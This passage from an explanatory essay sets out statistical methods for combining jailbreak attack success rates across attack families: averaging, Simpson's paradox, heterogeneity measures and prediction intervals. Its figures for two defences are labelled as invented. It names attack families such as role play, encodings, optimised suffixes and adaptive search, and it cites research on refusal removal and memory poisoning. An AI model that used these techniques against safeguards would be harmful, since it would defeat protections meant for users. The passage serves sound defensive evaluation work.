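When nobody knows the true mix of attacks, evaluators should report the break-even weight, which is more useful than either average. Readers may not know whether multi-turn attacks and adaptive search make up 5% or 15% of the attacks they face, but they can often tell whether the share is above or below 30%. It is probably well below 30% for a customer-service chatbot that mostly attracts bored users. It may well be above 30% for a model with access to hacking tools, at least if attacks are weighted by the damage they cause.

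Because the two hardest families had only 50 attempts each, the threshold's 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 20% to 39%. The company should therefore report the threshold as "about 30%" and put any extra testing budget into those two families.

### Near-copies

The number of datasets in a benchmark also affects the weights. Suppose the company finds a second role-play dataset, on which both defences have the same rates as on the first, and adds it to the table as a seventh row. The family average becomes 23.7% for A (166/7) and 24.3% for B (170/7), so A is now ahead, although neither defence has changed and the company has learned nothing new about attacks. A moved ahead because the extra row cut the combined weight of multi-turn attacks and adaptive search from 33.3% to 28.6%, below the break-even point.

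A second adaptive-search dataset would have the opposite effect, giving 34.4% for A and 27.1% for B. If the company instead merged role play and encodings into one family of disguises and averaged their rates, A would score 30.7% and B 26.0%. Attack families have no natural boundaries, so choosing whether to list two techniques separately or together also means choosing their weights. The average also depends on whether the undisguised request counts as an attack. The eight attacks tested by Nguyen and colleagues average 68.3% under the refusal-phrase rule, and counting the undisguised request as a ninth would lower that to 62.1%.

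Public benchmarks are prone to this problem because their builders tend to collect whatever datasets exist, and some kinds of attack have many more datasets than others. *A Statistical Audit of Physical AI Benchmark Redundancy* (2026) describes the same problem in tests of AI for the physical world, where an ability that several benchmarks measure gets too much weight in the overall score. *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces* (Berriaud and Wattenhofer, 2025) proposes a correction in which similar tasks share their weight. An extra dataset can also shift the pooled rate, but the effect depends on the dataset's size. With another 200 role-play attempts, the pooled rate would be 9.2% for A and 19.6% for B, almost the same as before.

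### When two systems face different attacks

So far both defences have faced the same attempts. If they don't, a pooled rate can put the worse system ahead even when the other one is safer against every attack. Here are two more invented systems, C and D:

| Attack family (invented data) | System C | System D |
|---|---|---|
| Direct requests | 18/900 (2%) | 1/100 (1%) |
| Multi-turn | 50/100 (50%) | 360/900 (40%) |
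| All attempts | 68/1,000 (6.8%) | 361/1,000 (36.1%) |

D has a lower attack success rate than C in both attack families, but its pooled rate is more than five times C's because multi-turn attacks made up 90% of the attempts against D and only 10% of those against C.

This reversal is called Simpson's paradox. *Simpson's Paradox in Clinical Research* (Bonovas and Piovani, 2023) explains it with a well-known comparison of two treatments for kidney stones. Open surgery succeeded more often than a less invasive operation on small stones (81 of 87 patients against 234 of 270) and on large ones (192 of 263 against 55 of 80). Across all patients, however, open surgery succeeded less often (78.0% against 82.6%), because doctors had mostly used it for large stones, which are harder to treat with either method.

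The remedy is to weight both treatments' results by the same mix of patients. Small stones made up 51% of all 700 cases. With weights of 51% for small stones and 49% for large ones, the success rate is 83.3% for open surgery and 77.9% for the other operation, so open surgery does better overall, as it does for each stone size.

Equal weights always prevent this kind of reversal. The difference between two averages with the same weights is the weighted sum of the differences in each family, so a system that is better in every family is also better on average. The earlier change in ranking between A and B was different because each system is better against some of the attacks.

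Evaluators should expect Simpson's paradox when they compare figures from developers who each chose their own attacks, or figures from live use. If direct requests almost never work on a well-defended model in live use, the people who keep trying will use harder attacks, so the model's good defence will raise its pooled rate.

The guarantee applies to averages of rates, not to every score. Developers of filters and other detectors often report the AUROC, which is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen bad case a higher score than a randomly chosen good one. Because the two cases may come from different groups, the overall AUROC is not an average of the groups' AUROCs. *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?* (2026) compared methods that estimate how likely a language model's answer is to be correct. In 238 pairs of methods, one method beat the other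 on each of four sets of questions. In 62 of those pairs, the other method did better when both were tested on the same mixture of the four sets, for at least one such mixture.

### A real average that hides a pattern

*Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models* (Contreras, 2025) describes a test of 20 commercial models in ten areas of risk, such as misinformation and self-harm. Contreras works for Aymara, which makes the testing tool. The tool generated 25 prompts for each area from a written policy, and an AI judge scored every answer as safe or unsafe. Contreras dropped 24 prompts whose answers the judge scored inconsistently, which left 4,520 answers. A person who checked 226 of them agreed with the judge on 93%.

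The score here is the share of safe answers, so higher is better. Across all models and areas the mean was 73.2%, the median 82.2% and the standard deviation 26.0 points. A mean that far below the median suggests a group of very low scores, and the results by area show where many of them are:

| Area | Mean of 20 models | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 95.7% | 77.3% | 100% |
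| Malicious use | 91.8% | 68.0% | 100% |
| Hate speech and bias | 91.1% | 68.2% | 100% |
| Illegal activities | 84.6% | 52.0% | 100% |
| Self-harm | 79.5% | 50.0% | 100% |
| Copyright | 76.6% | 27.3% | 100% |
| Child and animal abuse | 75.0% | 43.5% | 95.7% |
| Sexually explicit content | 60.0% | 8.7% | 100% |
| Unqualified professional advice | 53.8% | 20.0% | 90.0% |
| Privacy and impersonation | 24.3% | 9.1% | 45.5% |

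All 20 models gave safe answers to fewer than half of the prompts about privacy and impersonation. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 had the highest overall average, 86.2%, but scored 45.5% on these prompts. Cohere's Command R had the lowest average, 52.4%, but scored 90.9% on misinformation. A bank that chose a model by overall average would learn almost nothing about how the model handles personal data, and switching to another of the 20 would not solve the privacy problem.

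Part of this weakness may come from the definition of a safe answer. The policy forbids content falsely attributed to real people, but Contreras suggests that developers may deliberately allow some impersonation of public figures as satire. The average also weights the ten areas equally, although few users would care equally about them. Leaving out privacy and impersonation would raise the average to 78.7%.

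Uneven results also make averages hard to compare. In this evaluation, Contreras found no statistically significant difference between any two models, even though the highest and lowest averages were 34 points apart. The test treated each model's ten scores as independent readings, so the large differences between areas counted as noise. Comparing the models area by area would remove that noise and might well reveal significant differences between some of them.

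### The case for averages

The best argument for averages is that they are correct when the mix of attacks is known. Smith opposed the geometric mean, but held that one number can predict performance very accurately if the evaluator knows which programs will run and how often. A company with reliable records of the attacks on its product has similar knowledge, as long as attackers don't change their habits.

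Averages also need less data than separate rates for each attack family. The standard error of the 9.5-point gap between A's and B's pooled rates is about 1.4 points, so 1,000 attempts per defence are plenty to settle that comparison. But 50 attempts at adaptive search leave each defence's rate in that family uncertain by more than 10 points in either direction. Hait measured the difference in data needed using existing results from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. A method that sampled questions at random across subjects needed a median of 305 questions to establish which of two models was better on average, with all subjects weighted equally. A method that kept a separate guarantee for each subject needed 30,385. The second method was deliberately cautious, and others need fewer questions, but results by family will always require more data than a single average.

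Rankings by average often change little when the weights change. Hait ranked 15 models on MMLU with equal weights for subjects, with weights proportional to the number of questions, and with double weight for science and mathematics, and the order was identical each time. *FinTrace* (2026), which tests how well models use software tools for financial tasks, compares 13 models on nine measures. Leaving out each measure in turn, or grouping the measures differently, never swapped more than one of the 78 pairs of models. In *StoreBench*, moving weight from business results to reliability swapped only models that were close together in the middle of the table.

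These rankings are stable because a model that is good at one task tends to be good at the others. The top model in Hait's data beat the runner-up in all 57 subjects, so no set of weights could have reversed their order. Resistance to attacks is often less uniform. *MCP-SafetyBench* (2025) tried 20 types of attack on 13 models that use outside tools, and found that ten of the models resisted some types strongly but were very vulnerable to others. One type, identity injection, succeeded every time. When resistance is this uneven, evaluators can't assume that a ranking will hold under other weights, but they can check by recalculating it from existing results.

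## Measuring how much results differ between attack families

The choice of weights matters only when results are uneven, so anyone who publishes an average should also show how uneven they are. The simplest way is to give the range. Defence A's attack success rates run from 1% to 80%, and B's from 15% to 40%. Another option is the standard deviation across the six families, which is 34 percentage points for A and 9 for B. *TeleAI-Safety* (2025), a benchmark with 19 attack methods, reports the standard deviation beside each model's average. A low standard deviation isn't a good sign by itself, since it is also zero if every attack always succeeds.

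Both measures mix real differences with chance. If an attack truly succeeds 30% of the time, 50 attempts can easily give an observed rate anywhere between 17% and 43%. A defence that was equally strong against every attack family would therefore still show some spread, and smaller datasets would make it wider. Heterogeneity is the statistical term for differences beyond what chance would produce. Medical researchers measure it when they combine trials of a treatment in a meta-analysis, and the same calculation works here if each attack family is treated as a trial.

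### Log-odds and their sampling variance

The calculation starts from the uncertainty of each rate. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends printing a standard error next to every benchmark score. For a rate p from n independent attempts, it is

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

and a 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction. A's 80% on adaptive search has a standard error of 5.7 points, which gives an interval from 69% to 91%. The formula works badly near 0% and 100%. One success in 50 attempts would give an interval that starts at −2%.

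Meta-analysts usually avoid this by converting each rate to log-odds. The odds are the successes divided by the failures, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. Lin and Xu (2020), in *Arcsine‐based transformations for meta‐analysis of proportions*, give the formulas for x successes in n attempts:

y = ln(x / (n − x)), with sampling variance v = 1/x + 1/(n − x)

In log-odds, a rate of 50% becomes 0, 80% becomes 1.39 and 20% becomes −1.39. Log-odds have no upper or lower limit, so an interval calculated in log-odds can't go below 0% or above 100% when converted back to a rate. The variance is large when there are few successes or few failures, however many attempts there are.

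Like the geometric mean, log-odds give a lot of weight to small changes near 0%. A rise from 1% to 5% is 1.65 on the log-odds scale, while a rise from 60% to 80% is only 0.98.

For defence A, the calculation looks like this:

| Attack family (invented data) | Rate | Log-odds y | Variance v | Weight 1/v | Contribution to Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct requests | 1% | −4.60 | 0.202 | 4.95 | 49.9 |
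| Role play | 5% | −2.94 | 0.105 | 9.50 | 22.0 |
| Encodings | 10% | −2.20 | 0.111 | 9.00 | 5.4 |
| Optimised suffixes | 5% | −2.94 | 0.211 | 4.75 | 11.0 |
| Multi-turn | 60% | 0.41 | 0.083 | 12.00 | 40.1 |
| Adaptive search | 80% | 1.39 | 0.125 | 8.00 | 63.1 |

### Q, tau² and I²

The next step is a weighted mean of the log-odds. Each family's weight w is 1/v, so more precise results count for more:

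ȳ = (w₁y₁ + … + w₆y₆) / (w₁ + … + w₆)

For A this is −68.5/48.2 = −1.42. The formula 1/(1 + e^(−y)) turns log-odds back into a rate, here 19.4%.

Cochran's Q then adds up the squared distances from this mean, using the same weights:

Q = w₁(y₁ − ȳ)² + … + w₆(y₆ − ȳ)²

If all six families had the same true rate, Q would average about 5, the number of families minus one (the degrees of freedom, or df), and would exceed 11.1 only one time in twenty. Q is about 191.4 for A and 23.9 for B. Even B's value would arise by chance only about twice in 10,000 tests, so the true rates differ between families for both defences.

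Q tests for heterogeneity but doesn't measure its size. Cochrane warns in its training slides that the test often misses real differences when there are few trials and picks up unimportant ones when there are many.

The size is tau², the estimated variance of the true log-odds between families. DerSimonian and Laird's formula for it subtracts the part of Q that chance would produce and rescales the rest:

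tau² = (Q − df) / (S₁ − S₂/S₁)

Here S₁ is the sum of the weights and S₂ is the sum of their squares. If Q is smaller than df, tau² is set to zero. For A, tau² is 186.4/39.4, or about 4.74, and for B it is 18.9/114.1, or about 0.17. Its square root, tau, is easier to interpret because it is a standard deviation. Tau is 2.18 for A and 0.41 for B, so moving up by one tau multiplies an attacker's odds of success by about 9 under A and 1.5 under B.

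I² is the estimated share of the observed variation that is not due to chance:

I² = (Q − df) / Q

This too becomes zero if it would be negative. The results for both defences are:

| Measure (invented data) | Defence A | Defence B |
|---|---|---|
| Q, on 5 df | 191.4 | 23.9 |
| tau² | 4.74 | 0.17 |
| tau | 2.18 | 0.41 |
| I² | 97.4% | 79.1% |
| Common-effect mean | 19.4% | 20.1% |
| Random-effects mean | 14.2% | 23.3% |
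| Range of observed rates | 1% to 80% | 15% to 40% |

Six families are too few for any method to estimate a variance precisely. A standard method, Q-profile, finds the values of tau² that would make the observed spread neither surprisingly large nor surprisingly small. It gives a 95% interval for tau of 1.4 to 5.5 for A and 0.2 to 1.1 for B. The company can therefore be fairly confident that A is more uneven than B, but it can't tell precisely how much more. DerSimonian and Laird's formula needs only a calculator, but statisticians now prefer other estimators that require software.

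### What the two means refer to

The common-effect mean estimates a single true rate shared by every family, assuming that results differ only by chance. The Q test rejects this assumption for both defences, so there is no shared rate for 19.4% and 20.1% to estimate.

The two means could still describe the six families, but nobody would choose these weights. The weight 1/v equals n × p × (1 − p), which for a given n is largest when the rate is near 50%. A's 50 multi-turn attempts therefore get more than twice the weight of its 500 direct requests. The two hardest families, multi-turn and adaptive search, have 41% of the weight in A's mean and 15% in B's. The two means are almost equal partly because they average over different mixes of attacks. Using different weights also removes the protection against Simpson's paradox that comes from weighting both systems the same way.

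In a random-effects model, the families have different true rates. *Meta-Analysis with Untrusted Data* (Kaul and Gordon, 2024) describes the usual set-up, in which each observed result is a true result plus sampling noise, and the true results are drawn from a distribution. The mean is now the centre of that distribution. Each family's weight becomes 1/(v + tau²), where v is the family's sampling variance and tau² is the variance of the true rates. Because A's tau² is much larger than any of its sampling variances, its six weights are almost equal, between 16% and 17% each.

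The random-effects mean is 14.2% for A, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 49%, and 23.3% for B, with an interval of 17% to 31%. These intervals show the uncertainty about the centre of the distribution of rates across families. A prediction interval, which is wider, gives the range in which a new family's rate is likely to fall.

On this measure A looks much better than B, although A had the worse family average. This is because converting an average of log-odds back into a percentage gives the median rate, not the average rate. Half the families in A's distribution have rates below 14.2%, but many of the others have rates far above it. If the log-odds follow a bell curve with the estimated mean and tau, the average rate is about 26% for A and 24% for B, which puts B slightly ahead, as the family average did. The gap between the median and the average grows with heterogeneity.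 An evaluator who reports a random-effects mean for attack success rates should say whether it is the median or the average rate.

### Why I² is not a measure of size

Julian Higgins and Simon Thompson proposed I² in *Quantifying heterogeneity in a meta-analysis* (2002). They wanted a measure that depends on neither the number of trials, as Q does, nor the scale of measurement, as tau² does. In *Measuring inconsistency in meta-analyses* (2003), they and colleagues tentatively suggested calling I² values of 25%, 50% and 75% low, moderate and high. They had randomised trials in mind, but researchers in many other fields adopted the labels.

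The labels suggest that I² shows how large the differences are. In fact it compares the differences with the sampling error. If s² is the typical sampling variance of one family's result, then

I² ≈ tau² / (tau² + s²)

Larger datasets reduce s² but leave the true differences unchanged, so I² approaches 100% as the data grow. Suppose that three attack families succeed 10% of the time against a defence and three others succeed 11% of the time. If the observed rates match the true ones, I² is 0% with 500 attempts per family and 96.9% with 100,000. The second figure is almost the same as A's 97.4%, even though the success rates differ by at most one percentage point. With 100,000 attempts per family, tau is only 0.06.

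The company could make B look more uneven than A by testing it more. With ten times as many attempts and the same success rates, B's I² would rise from 79.1% to 97.9%, just above A's. B's tau would rise only from 0.41 to 0.45.

*Basics of meta-analysis* (Borenstein, Higgins and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a treatment that improves a score by 50 points on average. A doctor wants to know whether the effect ranges from 40 to 60 points across populations or from 10 to 90, but I² does not measure this.

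A high I² is especially uninformative for attack success rates. A success rate describes a single group, like the prevalence of a disease, whereas a medical trial compares two groups. *Reflections on the I-squared index for measuring inconsistency in meta-analysis* (Higgins and López-López, 2026) reports a median I² of 96.9% in a survey of 134 meta-analyses of prevalence, compared with 22% for Cochrane meta-analyses of trials with yes-or-no outcomes. Prevalence studies are often so large that even trivial differences exceed the sampling error. Benchmarks can have the same problem. *A meta-analysis on the performance of machine-learning based language models* (2025) combined 20 studies of how accurately models classify the sentiment of a text and obtained a Q of 518,042. That Q would give an I² of almost exactly 100%, whether the accuracies differed by a little or a lot.

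I² is also an unreliable estimate of the share it is meant to measure when there are few families. *The heterogeneity statistic I2 can be biased in small meta-analyses* (von Hippel, 2015) found that the bias is substantial. Part of it comes from replacing negative values with zero. Even if six families had identical true rates, I² would average about 13%. The value also depends on which version of the formula is used. Higgins and López-López applied different versions to the same 13 trials of a tuberculosis vaccine and got values from 47.4% to 94.2%.

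One recommendation is to describe heterogeneity with tau. For attack success rates, tau is a standard deviation of log-odds, which few readers can picture, so evaluators should print the raw range of success rates beside it. If they also give I², they should add the number of attempts in each family, so readers can see how much of a high value comes from the size of the test.

### Heterogeneity in the comparison itself

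So far each defence has had its own Q and tau. The company also wants to know whether A's advantage over B is consistent across attack families, which is closer to what a medical trial tests. The odds ratio measures that advantage within each family. It is the attacker's odds of success against B divided by the odds of success against A.

The ratio is 17.5 for direct requests, so the attacker's odds are far better against B, but it is 0.17 for adaptive search, where the odds are about six times better against A. Averaging the log ratios with inverse-variance weights and converting back gives a ratio of 1.9. A reader who saw only that figure would conclude that B is moderately worse. If we treat the results for A and B as independent, Q is 82.9 on 5 degrees of freedom and tau is 1.72, so the ratio varies a great deal between attack families.

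Neither Q nor tau shows whether the advantage changes direction. They could be just as large if A were always better, by a little in some families and by a lot in others. *Same Signal, Different Semantics* (2026), an analysis of AI agents that write software, treats each of 126 agent configurations as one study and pools the results with DerSimonian and Laird's method. To show direction, it reports next to every I² how many configurations had a positive effect and how many had a negative one. For the company, A does better in four families and B in two.

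### Families with few or no successes

If A had blocked all 500 direct requests, the log-odds for that family would be the logarithm of zero, which doesn't exist, and the variance would contain 1/0. The usual remedy is a continuity correction, which adds 0.5 to both the successes and the failures. The log-odds then become −6.91 and the variance 2.0.

This raises A's common-effect mean from 19.4% to 24.5%, even though A is now slightly safer than before. The variance for direct requests, the family where A does best, has grown tenfold, so that family has lost nine tenths of its weight. The random-effects mean correctly falls, from 14.2% to 12.5%, but like the geometric mean, it depends on the number that replaces the zero. Adding 0.1 instead of 0.5 gives 16.0%.

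Having only a few successes can also distort the heterogeneity estimate. Schwarzer, Chemaitelly and colleagues (2019), in *Seriously misleading results using inverse of Freeman‐Tukey double arcsine transformation in meta‐analysis*, combined five studies of hepatitis C prevalence in Nepal. The studies ranged from 29 people to more than 200,000, and the two smallest had one infection each. The random-effects calculation on log-odds gave a tau² of 1.18 and a pooled prevalence of 4.27 per 1,000. A model fitted directly to the counts gave a tau² of zero and a prevalence of 1.95 per 1,000. The log-odds formula overstated the precision of the two smallest studies, so their high rates counted as real heterogeneity.

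Many medical researchers avoid log-odds by using the Freeman–Tukey double arcsine transformation:

y = arcsin √(x/(n + 1)) + arcsin √((x + 1)/(n + 1))

Its variance is about 1/(n + 0.5), which depends only on the number of attempts, and it needs no correction for zeros. However, turning the pooled value back into a rate requires a single sample size, and a set of studies doesn't have one. Analysts usually use the harmonic mean of the sample sizes, which was 85 for the hepatitis studies. The resulting prevalence was 0.00 per 1,000, with a confidence interval from 0.00 to 0.00, which was lower than the result of any of the five studies. The same random-effects calculation gave 1.96 per 1,000 with the arithmetic mean of the sample sizes and 1.59 with the geometric mean. Safety benchmarks often combine very large and very small datasets, so the same error could easily occur there.

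Schwarzer and colleagues, like Lin and Xu, recommend a binomial mixed model. It keeps the idea of random effects but treats each count as what it is, a number of successes out of n attempts:

xᵢ ~ Binomial(nᵢ, pᵢ), with ln(pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ)) = μ + uᵢ and uᵢ ~ Normal(0, tau²)

Here μ is the mean log-odds and uᵢ is family i's difference from that mean. The model does not calculate each family's log-odds from its observed counts, so a zero count needs no correction. Standard statistical software can fit the model, but Lin and Xu caution that the fitting procedure may fail when there are fewer than about ten studies or ten events. The company has only six families, so it should compare the result with the simpler calculation and the raw table. A Bayesian version, which adds prior assumptions about μ and tau, can help if the evaluator has good grounds for those assumptions.

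### Repeated and shared requests

The variance formula assumes that attempts are independent, which repeated tries at the same request seldom are. Miller's remedy is a clustered standard error, which adds a term for every pair of results in the same group:

SE²(clustered) = SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

The sum runs over all ordered pairs of different results i and j from the same group, s is the score of one attempt, and s̄ is the average score. If results in a group tend to agree, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. Miller calculated clustered and ordinary standard errors for Anthropic models on two tests. On DROP, which asks many questions about each passage of text, the clustered standard error was 1.34 points and the ordinary one was 0.44. On MGSM, which contains the same mathematics questions in several languages, they were 1.62 and 0.86 points.

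Ignoring this makes heterogeneity look stronger than it is. Suppose the company's testers tried each request five times in every family, and two attempts at the same request have a correlation of 0.5. The true sampling variances are then 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3 times as large as the formula gives, so Q falls to a third of its former value. B's Q falls from 23.9 to 8.0, and chance alone would produce a value at least that large about 16% of the time. Its I² falls from 79% to 37%. The company could no longer be sure that B is uneven. A's Q would still be 63.8, far more than chance can explain.

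Testers who can run more attempts should therefore use them on new requests where possible. In one of Miller's examples, the questions' success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A second answer to each question reduces the variance of the average by a third, but adding more answers can never reduce it by more than two thirds in total.

Using the same requests in every attack family has the opposite effect and makes Q too small. If some requests are hard to break with any attack, an unusually hard set lowers all six rates together, so the differences between families are more precise than the formula for Q assumes. The size of this effect depends on how similar the attacks are. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* used a correlation called φ to measure the agreement between its two attack families on which requests they broke. φ was only 0.07 for the guard model and between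 0.11 and 0.21 for the other safeguards. These figures probably understate the agreement, because φ can't be high when one attack succeeds much more often than the other. With the priming prompt as the safeguard, 20 of the 22 attempts that worked for the weaker attack also worked for the stronger one.

Shared requests also help in comparing A with B. Miller recommends calculating the difference between two systems on each question and then the standard error of those differences. If the results for A and B had a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the 1.8-point gap between their family averages would fall from about 2.5 points to 1.8, which is still too large to settle which average is lower.

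Resampling can handle both kinds of dependence. *MemForm* (2026), a benchmark for attacks that plant false memories in AI agents, resamples whole test cases 10,000 times, which keeps linked questions together, and recalculates the success rates each time. The company could resample its requests in the same way, keeping each request's results from all six families together, and recalculate tau each time.

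A mixed model can also include the requests directly. *Same Model, Different Weakness* (2026), which tested models that accept images as well as text, gave each of its 363 prompts and 18 human raters a separate random effect. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) used a related model on 20,812 results, with random effects for the target model, the instruction template and the area of risk. It found that the instructions affected attack success almost as much as the choice of target model did.

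Neither method helps when two families are really the same attack. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) analysed eight safety benchmarks across 192 language models and found that three underlying factors explained most of the differences between models, so the benchmarks are not eight separate pieces of evidence. If the company added the second role-play dataset from the earlier example, A's tau would fall from 2.18 to 2.04, although A's results would be no more even across families.

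Judge errors can also make attack families look more different than they are. *When Scanners Lie* (2026) found that uncertainty about the judge's verdicts depended mainly on the type of attack and very little on the model under attack. This uncertainty was high for encodings and negligible for suffixes. Some of A's 10% rate on encodings could therefore be judge error, and the formulas can't separate that error from a real difference between families.

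### What safety papers report

Safety researchers rarely calculate Q or I². An exception is *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026), a study of techniques that remove a model's refusals. It reports Q, I² and DerSimonian and Laird's tau² for differences between pairs of models.

More often, researchers test whether results differ without estimating by how much. *MCP-SafetyBench* used an analysis of variance, a standard test for differences between group averages, on its 20 attack types. The p-value was about 3 × 10⁻⁴⁰, so chance can't explain the differences, but a p-value that small could come from huge differences or from modest ones in a large dataset. Readers need the success rates to tell which. *Safeguarding Efficacy in Large Language Models* (2025) used a rank-based test and likewise found a highly significant difference between six categories of harm (chi-squared 30.64 on 5 degrees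 of freedom).

Pan, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine*, used a chi-squared test as medical researchers use Q, but to compare models instead of attack families. They had an attacking agent alter medical exam questions that each of 16 models had answered correctly, over up to five rounds. The share of answers that became wrong had a median of 94% but still differed clearly between models (chi-squared 151.65 on 15 df), and the most robust model failed on 69%. In a second test, with open-ended health questions, they attacked only the six models that had done best without an attack. All six failed more than 70% of the time, and the differences between them were no larger than chance would produce (chi-squared 4.90 on 5 df, p = 0.43).

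## Predicting the result on an attack family not yet tested

Someone will eventually attack the company's model in a way its testers never tried. The random-effects model predicts the result by treating the new attack family as another draw from the same distribution as the six tested families.

### The mean and the next result

The 95% confidence interval for defence A's random-effects mean, about 3% to 49%, concerns only the centre of that distribution. A new family could land far from the centre, so a prediction interval also allows for the differences between families. Higgins, Thompson and Spiegelhalter proposed the usual formula in 2009:

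ȳ ± t × √(tau² + SE²)

ȳ is the random-effects mean in log-odds, SE is its standard error, and tau² is the estimated variance between families. The multiplier t comes from Student's t-distribution with k − 2 degrees of freedom, where k is the number of families. For six families, t is 2.78, compared with 1.96 for a very large number of families.

| Step (invented data) | Defence A | Defence B |
|---|---|---|
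| Mean log-odds ȳ | −1.80 | −1.19 |
| SE of the mean | 0.90 | 0.19 |
| tau² | 4.74 | 0.17 |
| √(tau² + SE²) | 2.36 | 0.45 |
| Multiplied by t | 6.54 | 1.25 |
| Prediction interval, log-odds | −8.34 to 4.74 | −2.44 to 0.06 |
| Prediction interval, success rate | 0.02% to 99% | 8% to 51% |

A's interval covers almost every possible success rate, so the company has learned almost nothing about how A would do against a new attack type. B's interval indicates that a near-total failure is unlikely, if the model's assumptions hold. Both intervals are for the true success rate, and the rate measured in a small test would vary even more.

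Running more attempts in the same six families would not help. With ten times as many attempts and the same success rates, A's interval would still run from 0.02% to 99%. Testing more families would narrow it, but even if the company knew A's mean and tau exactly, and they equalled the present estimates, the interval would still be 0.2% to 92%. For B it would be 12% to 40%.

The company can also forecast how its two defences will compare. Applying the formula to the odds ratios (the attacker's odds against B divided by the odds against A) gives a range from about 1/90 to 350, so either defence could turn out far better against the next attack.

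### Why six families are few

The ordinary confidence interval for the mean is itself too narrow when there are few families, because it treats the estimate of tau² as exact. Hartung and Knapp proposed a correction in 2001. It recalculates the standard error from the observed scatter of the results,

SE² = Σ wᵢ(yᵢ − ȳ)² / ((k − 1) × Σ wᵢ)

where wᵢ is the random-effects weight of family i, and takes t from the distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom. A's interval for the mean widens from 3%–49% to 1.5%–64%, and B's from 17%–31% to 16%–33%. Nearly all of the widening comes from t, which is 2.57 here.

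*Frequentist prediction intervals for random-effects meta-analysis via confidence-distribution propagation* (Noma and Schwarzer, 2026) tested such methods on 5,000 simulated meta-analyses per scenario. A 95% interval should contain the true value in 95% of these meta-analyses. Hartung–Knapp intervals for the mean came close to that. Ordinary intervals fell well short when there were few studies, and changing the estimator of tau² made almost no difference.

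Prediction intervals that plug in a single estimate of tau², as the formula above does, also contained the new result too rarely. The shortfall was worst with five studies and a small or moderate tau². In *Prediction intervals for random-effects meta-analysis based on confidence distributions and Edgington's method*, Kronthaler and Held (2025) also found that intervals which ignore the uncertainty in tau² typically fail to contain the new result as often as they should, while their own typically reached 95% with more than three studies.

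The problem probably affects B more than A. A's tau² is so much larger than its sampling variances that the six family results can be treated as almost exact, which makes the t multiplier about right. B's tau² is not much larger than the sampling variances of its smaller families. The 95% interval for B's tau runs from 0.2 to 1.1. The prediction interval would be about 15% to 31% at the low end and about 3% to 77% at the high end, so an interval of 8% to 51% looks more exact than it is.

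Noma and Schwarzer use many values of tau² instead of one. Their method draws a tau² at random, in proportion to how well each value fits the observed Q, then draws a mean plausible for that tau², then draws a new result around that mean. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the new results is the prediction interval. They applied it to six trials of a drug against stroke, for which the usual estimate of tau² was zero. The plug-in interval for the odds ratio in a new trial was 0.24 to 0.59, and theirs was 0.20 to 0.77. In simulations with few studies and little heterogeneity, their intervals were sometimes slightly too wide. They warn that the underlying model is less accurate for rare events, which would include A's five successes in 500 direct requests.

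### A worked case from text classification

*Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification* (Piccolo, De Nicolò and colleagues, 2026) used these tools to compare how well AI systems label social-media posts as joy, sadness, anger or fear across datasets. One system, Jev, is a commercial model that picks from a fixed list of answers and had no training on these datasets. The researchers mainly compared it with a smaller language model, which they trained separately on each of ten datasets before testing it there. They scored both by macro-F1, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1 that gives each emotion equal weight.

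On average Jev scored 0.009 lower, which looks like a tie. But it was clearly better on one German dataset, by about 0.13, and clearly worse on a large English one, by 0.18. Piccolo and colleagues estimated tau² by restricted maximum likelihood (REML), one of the methods that need software, and used the Hartung–Knapp method for the mean:

| Jev minus the trained model | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Random-effects mean | −0.011 |
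| 95% confidence interval for the mean | −0.074 to 0.052 |
| tau | 0.085 |
| 95% prediction interval for a new dataset | −0.22 to 0.20 |

The last row follows from the formula. The confidence interval implies a standard error of about 0.028, so √(tau² + SE²) is 0.089. With ten datasets, t is 2.31, so the prediction interval extends 0.21 on either side of the estimate. On an eleventh dataset, either system could win by a wide margin. If tau stayed the same, adding more datasets would not narrow the interval beyond about −0.18 to 0.16.

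They use separate wording for the two kinds of conclusion. A result holds "on our datasets" if the average over the test sets is significant, and is "generalisable to new datasets" if the random-effects mean is also significant. Jev beat a second model, which was trained on datasets other than the one under test, by an average of 0.083 over eight test sets (95% interval 0.063 to 0.102), a clear advantage on those sets. The advantage was not significant under the random-effects model (p = 0.085), and the prediction interval ran from −0.13 to 0.29.

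Even the stronger label, "generalisable", describes the mean advantage. Jev's advantage of 0.155 over the first model, when that model was also trained elsewhere, counts as generalisable, yet its prediction interval extends slightly below zero. Six of the ten test sets form three pairs, each from one source in two languages, so the study has fewer independent datasets than the calculation assumes.

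### Is a new attack a draw from the same distribution?

Every prediction interval assumes exchangeability. Attack families are exchangeable if, before seeing any results, an evaluator has no reason to expect a higher or lower success rate from one than from another. The evaluator can then use the tested families to predict the result on a new one. Medical researchers can sometimes defend this assumption when predicting how well a treatment will work at a new hospital, because nobody chose that hospital to make the treatment fail. The assumption is harder to defend for attack families, because attackers choose their methods to defeat a model's defences.

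An attacker who selects the strongest of several new attack families breaks the assumption, even if each family is drawn from the same distribution as the tested ones. A single new family has a 2.5% chance of landing above the upper end of a 95% prediction interval. If an attacker develops 20 new families and keeps the best, the chance rises to 40%, assuming the company knows the mean and tau exactly.

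Developers also make the tested families unrepresentative by training models against them. If A's developers trained it on examples of role play and encodings, the low success rates of those attacks against A partly reflect that training, which will not have covered a new family. This could bias the mean and tau² as well as the interval.

The company's table shows how this can go wrong. If its testers had run only the first four families, A's random-effects mean would have been 4.1%, with an ordinary confidence interval of 2% to 10% and a prediction interval of 0.06% to 75%. The other two families had rates of 60% and 80%. The 60% is inside the prediction interval and the 80% is just outside, although that family's true rate could be inside because it was tested with only 50 attempts.

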